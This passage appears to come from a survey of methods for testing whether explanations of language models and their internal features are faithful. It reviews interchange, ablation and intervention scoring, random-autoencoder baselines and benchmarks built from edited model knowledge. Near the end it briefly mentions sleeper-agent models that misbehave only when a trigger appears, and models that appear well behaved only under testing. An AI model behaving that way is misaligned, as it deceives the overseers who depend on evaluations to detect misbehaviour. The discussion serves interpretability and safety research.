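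Let $s$ be the source prompt, $b$ the base prompt and $a$ the neuron. $M(s)$ is the full state of the model when it processes $s$, and $\tau$ picks out the output of interest. The description passes if, for every pair of prompts,

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big), \quad \text{where } z = \text{GetVals}(M(s), a)$$

GetVals returns the neuron's value in the source run, and $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is the base run with that value inserted. The model must be able to do the task without errors, because otherwise a failure might come from the model's own error.

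The experiments on GPT-2 XL used other tasks, two for each of six concepts. These concepts cover about 27 percent of OpenAI's descriptions.

| Concept | Share of descriptions (%) | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13 | Convert miles to kilometers |
| Verbs | 9 | Put "play" in the past tense |
| Locations | 4 | Name a country's capital |
| Names of people | 1 | Choose "he" or "she" to match a name |
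| Time expressions | 0.3 | Name the day after Wednesday |
| Plural endings | 0.1 | Choose a verb to match "trees" |

Huang and colleagues expected concepts to be spread over many neurons, so they swapped groups of neurons, from 1 percent of a layer to all of it. They chose the groups by the neurons' descriptions, by how closely the neurons' activations matched the concept in the test prompts, or at random. For each task, they counted in how many of 256 prompt pairs the swap produced the source prompt's answer.

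Swapping whole layers had strong effects, especially in the first layer. But on most tasks, groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random groups. Groups chosen by descriptions of numbers did better than random groups, but far worse than groups chosen by activation.

### Whether neurons are the wrong unit

As with the activation tests, one could reply that single neurons are the wrong thing to describe. If 300 neurons each carry a small part of the information about the year, replacing one will hardly affect the answer, even if "years" describes all 300 correctly. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They partly agree with this reply, concluding that individual neurons aren't the best unit for understanding causal effects.

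This reply accounts better for the failure of single neurons than for the failure of groups. All three ways of choosing a group swapped the same number of neurons, so the unit was the same. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80 percent of the layer's effect, so the layer did contain neurons that mattered, but choosing neurons by their descriptions didn't find them.

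But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the descriptions. The activation-based groups were chosen using the test prompts, and some concepts had too few descriptions to fill a group. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so 0.1 percent is about six, but the smallest group contained 64. Most of the neurons chosen for plural endings must therefore have had descriptions about something else. The descriptions beat random choice only for numbers, the concept with the most descriptions. This is consistent with a shortage of descriptions hurting the other results, although verbs were also common and their descriptions didn't beat random choice.

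The result is therefore good evidence that the descriptions are a poor guide to which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that any particular description is wrong about its neuron's small contribution.

### Ablation scoring

Ablating part of a network means removing its activation or replacing it with an uninformative value. Researchers often measure a component's importance by comparing the model's performance with and without it (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*). OpenAI's 2023 study adapted this idea to score descriptions.

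The predictor estimates the neuron's activations from the description, as in simulation scoring. The experimenter then runs the model with these estimates in place of the real activations. If the description is good, the model's next-token predictions should barely change. For comparison, the experimenter also runs the model with the neuron fixed at its average activation:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}(m_{\text{est}}(x),\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}(m_{\text{avg}}(x),\, m(x))\big]}$$

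Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal predictions on text $x$, and $m_{\text{est}}(x)$ and $m_{\text{avg}}(x)$ are its predictions with the estimated and average activations. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A score of 1 means the estimates work as well as the real activations, and 0 means they work no better than the average activation. If the divergence is 0.010 with the average activation and 0.008 with the estimates, the score is 0.2.

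Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard of OpenAI's two scoring methods. Its advantage is that it gives more weight to errors that affect the model's output. If the predictor misses an activation that nothing later in the network uses, the score doesn't fall.

But the description doesn't have to include the neuron's effect. "Active on periods" could score 1 both for a neuron that capitalizes the next word and for one that counts sentences, because accurate estimates would preserve the model's behavior in either case. The score is also unreliable for a neuron with almost no effect, because the denominator is then close to zero.

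### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues test descriptions of a feature's effect on the model's output. Some features are much easier to describe this way. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the researchers found no simple description of the texts that activate it.

The experimenters begin with 40 excerpts that activate the feature and cut each one off at the first token where the feature is active. They use 10 of these prompts to write the description. They give a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the next tokens that become more likely when they increase the feature's activation, and it summarizes what those tokens have in common. For scoring, the target model continues each of the other 30 prompts for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's activation increased.

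The scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't see the feature's activations. It reads a continuation followed by a sentence stating that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, such as "Asia" or "numbers". The experimenters record how probable the scorer finds the feature's description as the end of that sentence. If $z$ is the description, $i$ a continuation with the change and $g$ a normal one, the score is

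$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

averaged over prompts $x$. If "Asia" had a probability of 1 percent after normal text and 4 percent after the changed text, that pair would contribute $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A score of zero means that the change made the description no more likely.

Features from a trained sparse autoencoder scored higher than features from a random one, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores were higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output.

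In one late layer, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Each feature had two descriptions, one based on the texts that activated it and one based on its effects, so this doesn't mean that the same description did badly on one test and well on the other. Still, the result suggests that a low fuzzing score is a poor reason to call a feature meaningless.

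### Descriptions based on a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, directly compared descriptions based on inputs with descriptions based on outputs. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the descriptions from one of three kinds of evidence:

- **Activating texts:** the passages on which the feature is most active, as in the usual method.
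- **Vocabulary projection:** the tokens that the feature most directly promotes or suppresses. If $v_f$ is the feature's direction in the network, the score for each token comes from $w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$, where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally converts activations into token scores. The describing model sees the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
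- **Token change:** the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers fix the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts.

The last two methods need at most about a hundredth of the computation of the first. They can also produce a very different description. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but it promoted words about war. Together, these suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". When the researchers compared input-based and projection-based descriptions of 100 features, they judged 41 pairs similar and 13 unrelated. In the other 46, the projection-based description was more general or added another aspect. All 100 features had descriptions that passed the tests below, so unrelated pairs may be more common among features in general.

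#### The two tests

In the input-based test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five.

In the output-based test, the target model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four settings of the feature. The researchers produce two more sets of texts by changing two random features instead. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and picks which of the three sets matches it, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

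The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. The first three groups are sparse autoencoder features, and the last is individual neurons. "Residual" features come from the running total that each layer adds to, and "MLP" features come from what a layer's neurons add to that total.

| Evidence for the description | Gemma 2 2B residual: input / output | Gemma 2 2B MLP: input / output | Llama 3.1 8B residual: input / output | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons: input / output |
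|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, one description from the combined evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, separate descriptions joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

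Of the single methods, using activating texts gave the best descriptions of what activates a feature. But for Gemma's MLP features, these descriptions passed the output test only 35.1 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Choosing descriptions by simulation score hardly helped. For the Llama neurons, generating several descriptions and keeping the one with the highest simulation score achieved 89.8 percent on the input test but only 39.0 percent on the output test.

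Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-based descriptions better capture a feature's effects. This holds for both Gemma groups and for the neurons, but not for Llama's residual features, where vocabulary projection did worse than activating texts and token change did about the same. Combining all the evidence helped more consistently.

Even the better scores leave a lot unexplained. If a judge knew the answer for a fraction $q$ of features and guessed the rest, it would be right $q + (1-q)/3$ of the time. A score of 49.2 percent therefore corresponds to knowing the answer for about 24 percent of features, and a score of 66.9 percent to about 50 percent.

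The input scores aren't comparable between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. A description fails if its feature stays inactive on all ten sentences, because both averages are then zero. This is common for rarely active features and probably explains scores as low as 18 percent. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so even a meaningless description would pass about half the time.

#### Activating "dead" features

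Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that trigger "dead" features, which researchers have never seen activate. For each of 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the feature's description and the tokens it promotes. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual features and 9.1 percent of the MLP features. In 73 percent of these successes, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one other token. This shows that the features can activate, but not that they do so on text the model would normally receive.

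### Baselines with random parts

Features that training has barely shaped can still score highly on a test that changes them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the network. One baseline froze the encoder and another froze the decoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move only slightly.

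On Gemma 2 2B, the best baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on causal editing, while a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and 0.72. The interpretability score is accuracy on a detection test. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without disturbing others. For example, after the experimenters copy some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

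#### How random the baselines were

The causal editing result applies only to the soft-frozen decoder. The score fell to between 0.55 and 0.59 with a fully frozen decoder, and was between 0.40 and 0.64 with a frozen encoder. An edit that did nothing should score about 0.5, because it would leave every other fact intact, so editing with a fully frozen decoder achieved little.

The soft-frozen directions were also not entirely random. They could move from their starting points as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of them could match a given concept's direction this closely is negligible. But a partial match may be enough. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, whereas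 two random directions in this network would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so the freedom to move seems to have helped somewhat.

The interpretability result has a similar explanation. In the soft-frozen version, the encoder is trained normally, so training can still shape when each feature is active, which is what the descriptions predict. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7.

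#### What this implies for interventional scores

In causal editing, the experimenters train a mask that selects which of 73,728 features to copy. They don't need to know what any feature represents, so the method doesn't test descriptions. A high score shows that some combination of features can make the edit, but not that the feature described as "countries" is the one that matters, or even that any single feature stands for a country.

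Interventional scores therefore need random baselines as much as simulation scores do. Paulo and colleagues included a random baseline, and its features had effects that were hard to describe. But their random autoencoder was entirely untrained, which makes it easier to beat than a soft-frozen one. Intervention scoring on soft-frozen features would be a stricter test.

The results also depend on the layer. In a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on causal editing. An edit with no effect should score about 0.5, so the similar scores may mean only that none of the autoencoders could make the edits. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current metrics, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

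### Changes too large to occur naturally

A large enough change to almost any feature can make it look meaningful. Paulo and colleagues point out that a strong intervention can force the model to produce the same few words whatever the prompt, and those words are easy to describe. They therefore compare features only under equally strong interventions, measured by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities (the KL divergence).

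Gur-Arieh and colleagues also control the strength of the change, using KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. When they tried 0.5 and 1 on 800 features, the scores were similar but more of the text was degenerate, so one could not tell from the score alone that the model was no longer behaving normally.

Equalizing the effect creates another problem, because a feature that barely influences the model on ordinary text has to be amplified much more to reach the same divergence. Its description may then be accurate about what the feature does when amplified but irrelevant to the model's usual behavior. Reporting how far each activation had to move from its normal range would help readers judge whether this has happened.

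Interchange interventions avoid extreme values because they copy a value the neuron had on another prompt. The combination may still be unnatural, since one neuron's value comes from a prompt about 2000 and everything else comes from a prompt about 2023.

### Other features that compensate

A feature can matter even if changing it has no effect, just as removing a clue from a medical question may not change the diagnosis if another clue is enough to establish it. If three features each encode the year and later layers use the year that most of them encode, changing any one feature doesn't change the answer. Later layers may also partly offset a change.

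In Huang and colleagues' experiments, swapping neurons in the middle and later layers affected the answer only when it was done in several consecutive layers at once. This could be because several layers hold the same information, or because each layer makes a different small contribution. If changing one feature has no effect, that therefore isn't enough to reject its description, although a change that has the predicted effect is good evidence for it.

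### Effects too vague to match

Even a clear effect can be hard to compare with a vague description. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of OpenAI's neuron descriptions. The description "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients, so readers could disagree about whether a paragraph on pasta matches it.

Some effects are also hard to put into words. Vocabulary projection and token change both rely on lists of tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that these methods may not work for features that track something like a word's position. The output test can also be confusing, because two of its four settings push the feature up and two push it down, and the judge sees all the resulting texts together without knowing which should contain more of the concept and which less.

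As in the activation tests, a vague description can pass too easily because the other two sets of texts come from random features. The description "food" could pass for a feature that promotes only words about pizza, unless the other sets came from features for pasta and bread.

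## Checking the tests on explanations known to be true or false

Researchers can check a faithfulness test by running it on explanations they already know to be true or false and counting its mistakes. But they rarely know why a model gave an answer, so several groups have built cases in which they control what causes the answer.

Some controls use obviously bad explanations, such as the FORCED arguments for false answers or the feature descriptions shuffled between features. Showing that a metric isn't gameable means only that explanations with no information about what mattered can't score high. A harder check needs two equally reasonable-sounding justifications for the same answer, only one of which is true of the model.

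### Pairs made by editing a model's knowledge

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make pairs of true and false explanations by editing facts stored in a model. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they insert the false claim that Rihanna is a researcher into one copy of the model, and the false claim that she is a lawyer into another. Both copies should answer "no". "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then a true explanation of the first copy's answer and a false explanation of the second's.

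A good metric should give the true explanation the higher score. The proportion of pairs in which it does so is its causal diagnosticity:

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{F}_M(u) > \mathcal{F}_M(v)\big]$$

Here $Z$ is the set of pairs, $u$ is the true explanation, $v$ is the false one, and $\mathcal{F}_M$ is the metric's score for an explanation of the edited model $M$. Zaman and Srivastava compare the results with 0.5, the value for a metric that picks between the two explanations at random.

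In the main experiments, the edit is a sentence in the prompt that states the new fact. The explanations are ready-made sentences about that fact, because the models' own explanations often failed to mention it. Besides fact-checking, there are three tasks:

- Analogies, such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". The edit moves France's capital elsewhere, so the model can still answer "France" because Paris is a French city, but not because it is the capital.
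- Counting, such as how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The edit turns countertops into fruit and grapes into furniture, so the answer is still two.
- Questions that take several steps, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The edit changes the number of Khan's children from sixteen to seven or eleven, which is still more than Caesar's three.

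The study compares seven metrics. One is the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues. Another is simulatability, which measures how much more accurate a predictor becomes when it sees the explanation. Four metrics each change the chain of thought in one way (cutting it short, replacing it with dots, adding a mistake or paraphrasing it) and measure how much the answer's probability changes. The seventh, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same words in the question influenced both the answer and the explanation. Each cell lists the score for Qwen 2.5 7B first, then the score for Gemma 2 9B.

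| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion test | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |
| Cutting short | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
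| Replacing with dots | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |

No metric scored significantly above 0.5 in all eight cases. Paraphrasing came closest, with significant results in five, but it never scored above 0.61. Replacing the reasoning with dots picked out the true explanation 82 percent of the time for Qwen and 28 percent for Gemma on the same task. The metrics were not reliably better on larger models. Between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, paraphrasing's score rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on analogies.

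### What the low scores mean

The scores near zero are less bad than they look, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. A metric that can only pass or fail an explanation will often give both explanations the same verdict, and one that passed explanations at random half the time would score 0.25. The insertion test's zeros probably mean that it gave the true and false explanations the same verdict, not that it rated the false ones higher. Zaman and Srivastava also found that metrics with a continuous score do much better than pass/fail versions of the same metrics. Some of that improvement comes only from breaking ties, and adding a small random number to each verdict would have the same effect.

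Simulatability had almost no chance of succeeding, because the predictor guessed the answer to the original question and both explanations imply the same answer to it. An edited question could have separated them. According to their true explanations, the first copy of the model should answer "yes" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" and the second should answer "no". The study didn't include such a test, so its results are little evidence about counterfactual simulatability.

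The four tests that alter a chain of thought have a different problem because they measure whether the answer depends on the text, while the benchmark's labels record whether the text is accurate. If the prompt already includes the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, the model may not need an explanation that repeats it, so removing the true explanation might have very little effect on the answer.

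The labels are also correct only if the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared how predictable each explanation was for the edited model, assuming the true one should be more predictable. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies. The edit to the analogies contradicts well-known facts, so it may not have taken effect. Alternatively, "The capital of France is Paris" may be predictable only because it is so common. Either way, CC-SHAP's scores of 0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on the analogies are hard to interpret.

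Even a successful edit doesn't guarantee that the model used the new fact. The answer to the question about Genghis Khan is "yes" before and after the edit, so a model could ignore the number of children and answer from memory. The fact-checking edits are more convincing because they should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

The researchers repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, a method that edits a model's weights instead of its prompt. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores, and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But that correlation depends on the two metrics that scored near zero both times. Among the other six rows, it is about −0.4. The metric that replaces the reasoning with dots, the best one for Qwen on this task, fell from 0.82 to 0.46 with MEMIT. The benchmark shows that these metrics are unreliable in the settings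 it covers, but it doesn't reliably rank them.

### Explanations unfaithful by construction

An earlier study, *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022), made explanations bad by withholding information from the model that wrote them. The explanations were for a classifier that decides whether a picture implies a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. A separate model normally saw the sentence, the picture and the classifier's answer before writing an explanation, but for the check it saw only one of the three.

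The study compared three metrics, including the leakage-adjusted score and label-rationale association. The leakage-adjusted score limits the credit an explanation gets for giving away the answer. Label-rationale association measures whether noise in the input affects the answer and the explanation similarly.

The third was a new metric that turns the explanation into an edit. Suppose the classifier accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is that a dog is an animal. The edited sentence is "The animal is barking at the girl", and the classifier should accept that too. The closer the classifier's output is to the answer the explanation implies, the higher the score.

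| What the explaining model saw | Leakage-adjusted score | Label-rationale association | New metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, picture and answer | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.126 |
| Sentence only | −0.035 | 0.561 | −0.200 |
| Picture only | −0.063 | 0.298 | −0.055 |
| Answer only | 0.068 | 0.630 | −0.245 |

The leakage-adjusted score was highest for explanations written from the answer alone. These explanations can't describe anything about the picture or the sentence, but their wording may still reveal the answer. Explanations written with all the information scored highest on the other two metrics.

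Some of the deficient explanations were probably nonsense, which is easy to detect. Those written from the sentence alone are a better test, because their wording resembled human explanations almost as closely as the complete ones did (0.233 against 0.245 on a standard measure). However, Sia and colleagues acknowledge that giving the explaining model all the inputs doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. The model had no access to the classifier's internals, so the study has explanations that are very likely false but none known to be true.

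People can also supply the labels. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tested eleven detection methods against experts' judgments of whether each of more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models was faithful. Experts can spot a contradiction or an unsupported step, but they can't observe how the model reached its answer. A method that agrees with them may therefore be detecting poor arguments, and could miss a coherent but false explanation.

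### Functions with known rules

Descriptions of a network's parts are easier to check if researchers replace the parts with functions they wrote themselves. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 such functions. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters, and others score how closely a word relates to a topic. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. A language model tries inputs, observes the outputs and describes the rule.

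The researchers scored descriptions in two ways. For arithmetic and letter functions, the language model also wrote code, which they ran and compared with the real function. For all functions except the arithmetic ones, a judge read the description and picked which of three examples matched it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

GPT-4's code reproduced the letter functions 23 percent of the time, while its descriptions of the same functions scored 82 percent with the judge. The first figure may be too low, because code can fail over a small programming error. But the judge's test is lenient, since two of the three examples come from other functions and a vague description may be enough to exclude them. For functions with an exception, like the one about capitals, only two of the ten test questions concern the exception, so a description that omits it could still score 80 percent.

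In one case, GPT-4 investigated a function for road transport. It found high scores for "car" and "bus", 0.13 for "train" and almost nothing for "airplane", and concluded that the function responds to ground transportation. Trains are also ground transportation, so the low score for "train" was evidence against this conclusion. On topic functions, GPT-4 scored 56 percent when it chose all the words itself and 89 percent when it started with a list that included two relevant ones. When choosing its own words, it tended to begin with common ones such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function for arachnids.

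GPT-4 failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately, but that model is long out of date. The difference between the scoring methods matters more here, and it could be found only because the rules were known. The functions are much simpler than parts of a real network, though, and some of the rules are approximate. For example, the topic functions use a language model to score words, and it gave related words an average score of 0.85 and unrelated words 0.08.

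### Models with known preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave real language models a known rule and asked them to report it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five ways, including size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character always preferred the option with the higher total:

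$$\text{value} = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, adjusted to a common scale. The models were given 50 choices per character but never the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo as a large one, so common sense was no help in guessing his preferences.

After training, the models made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers estimated the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows how those reports correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices.

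| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report weights for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The reports therefore contained information about the new preferences, and training made the reports more accurate. Training also improved accuracy for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't set, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. All these correlations may understate the reports' accuracy, because the researchers estimated each character's five weights from only 50 choices, or 100 for the new characters.

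Unlike most mention tests, this design checks the direction and relative size of each influence. It doesn't show that the models found the weights by introspection. Plunkett and colleagues note that learning to make the choices could also have taught the models to describe them correctly. A model might learn that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and use this both to choose a condo and to answer questions about him. Its reports would still be accurate, but the same ability might not help it explain a decision that isn't based on a weighted sum.

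### Whether consistent behavior is enough

Known causes can reveal a test's mistakes, but they don't settle what the test should measure. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that self-consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if unrelated parts of the network produced them. A "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, could seem consistent until someone happened to include the trigger. Parcalabescu and Frank compare existing tests to a police interrogation, which may take hours to expose a contradiction, and would prefer something closer to a lie detector.

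Researchers ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks. For one Llama 2 model on a single task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1 to 65 percent depending on the test. GPT-2 passed almost every test that required its answer to stay the same and failed almost every test that required it to change, because it largely ignored the edits. These results show that the tests are not interchangeable. Some of them may still measure faithfulness, since they check different things. Some check whether an explanation mentions an influence, and others check whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

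Parcalabescu and Frank developed CC-SHAP as a step toward the model's internals. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer, by hiding random selections of words, and does the same for every word of the explanation. After averaging over the explanation, it compares the two lists of contributions:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{c_A \cdot c_E}{\lVert c_A\rVert\,\lVert c_E\rVert}$$

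Here $c_A$ and $c_E$ are the lists for the answer and the explanation. The score is 1 if the same words mattered in the same proportions, and it can fall to −1. Parcalabescu and Frank say that this too measures self-consistency. The score can also miss a false reason, because "Rihanna is a researcher" and "Rihanna is a lawyer" may depend on the same words in the question. This could be why CC-SHAP scored only 0.54 to 0.60 on the fact-checking pairs.

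The main reply is that an explanation can be a claim about behavior, as in Karvonen and colleagues' definition, and editing the input tests such a claim directly. Sia and colleagues similarly argue that a faithfulness measure should reflect how useful an explanation is, including whether it helps people predict what the model will do when the input changes slightly. On this view, the problem in the sleeper agent case is that the experimenter tried too few edits, not that they used behavior as evidence.

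Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose training models to be self-consistent, by rewarding them when their answers to related questions agree and their descriptions of themselves match what they do. For example, if a model's answer is "I would refuse this request but not that one", it should refuse only the first. They consider this goal easier to specify than the right answer to every question, but warn that a model might meet it by giving bland answers that never conflict. They also concede that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, since a model could learn to appear well behaved in a consistent way when tested. They hope this becomes harder to sustain as the range of tests grows.

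Both sides can accept a failed prediction as evidence against an explanation, and both treat a pass as provisional. They disagree about an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of every edit but comes from a part of the network that played no part in producing the answer. Someone who wants to predict behavior could call it faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank would not. They would look in the model's weights and circuits for evidence that the explanation describes the process behind the answer. They admit it's unclear how much the processes that produce the explanation and the answer could differ before the explanation stopped being faithful.

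When an explanation is about the network's internals, an experiment can address both concerns. Pres and colleagues give the example of asking a model which layer retrieves the location of Paris. An experimenter can then copy that layer's activations from a prompt about Rome into "Paris is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. This still tests whether the model's description matches its behavior, but it does so by editing the layer inside the network that the model identified as the cause.
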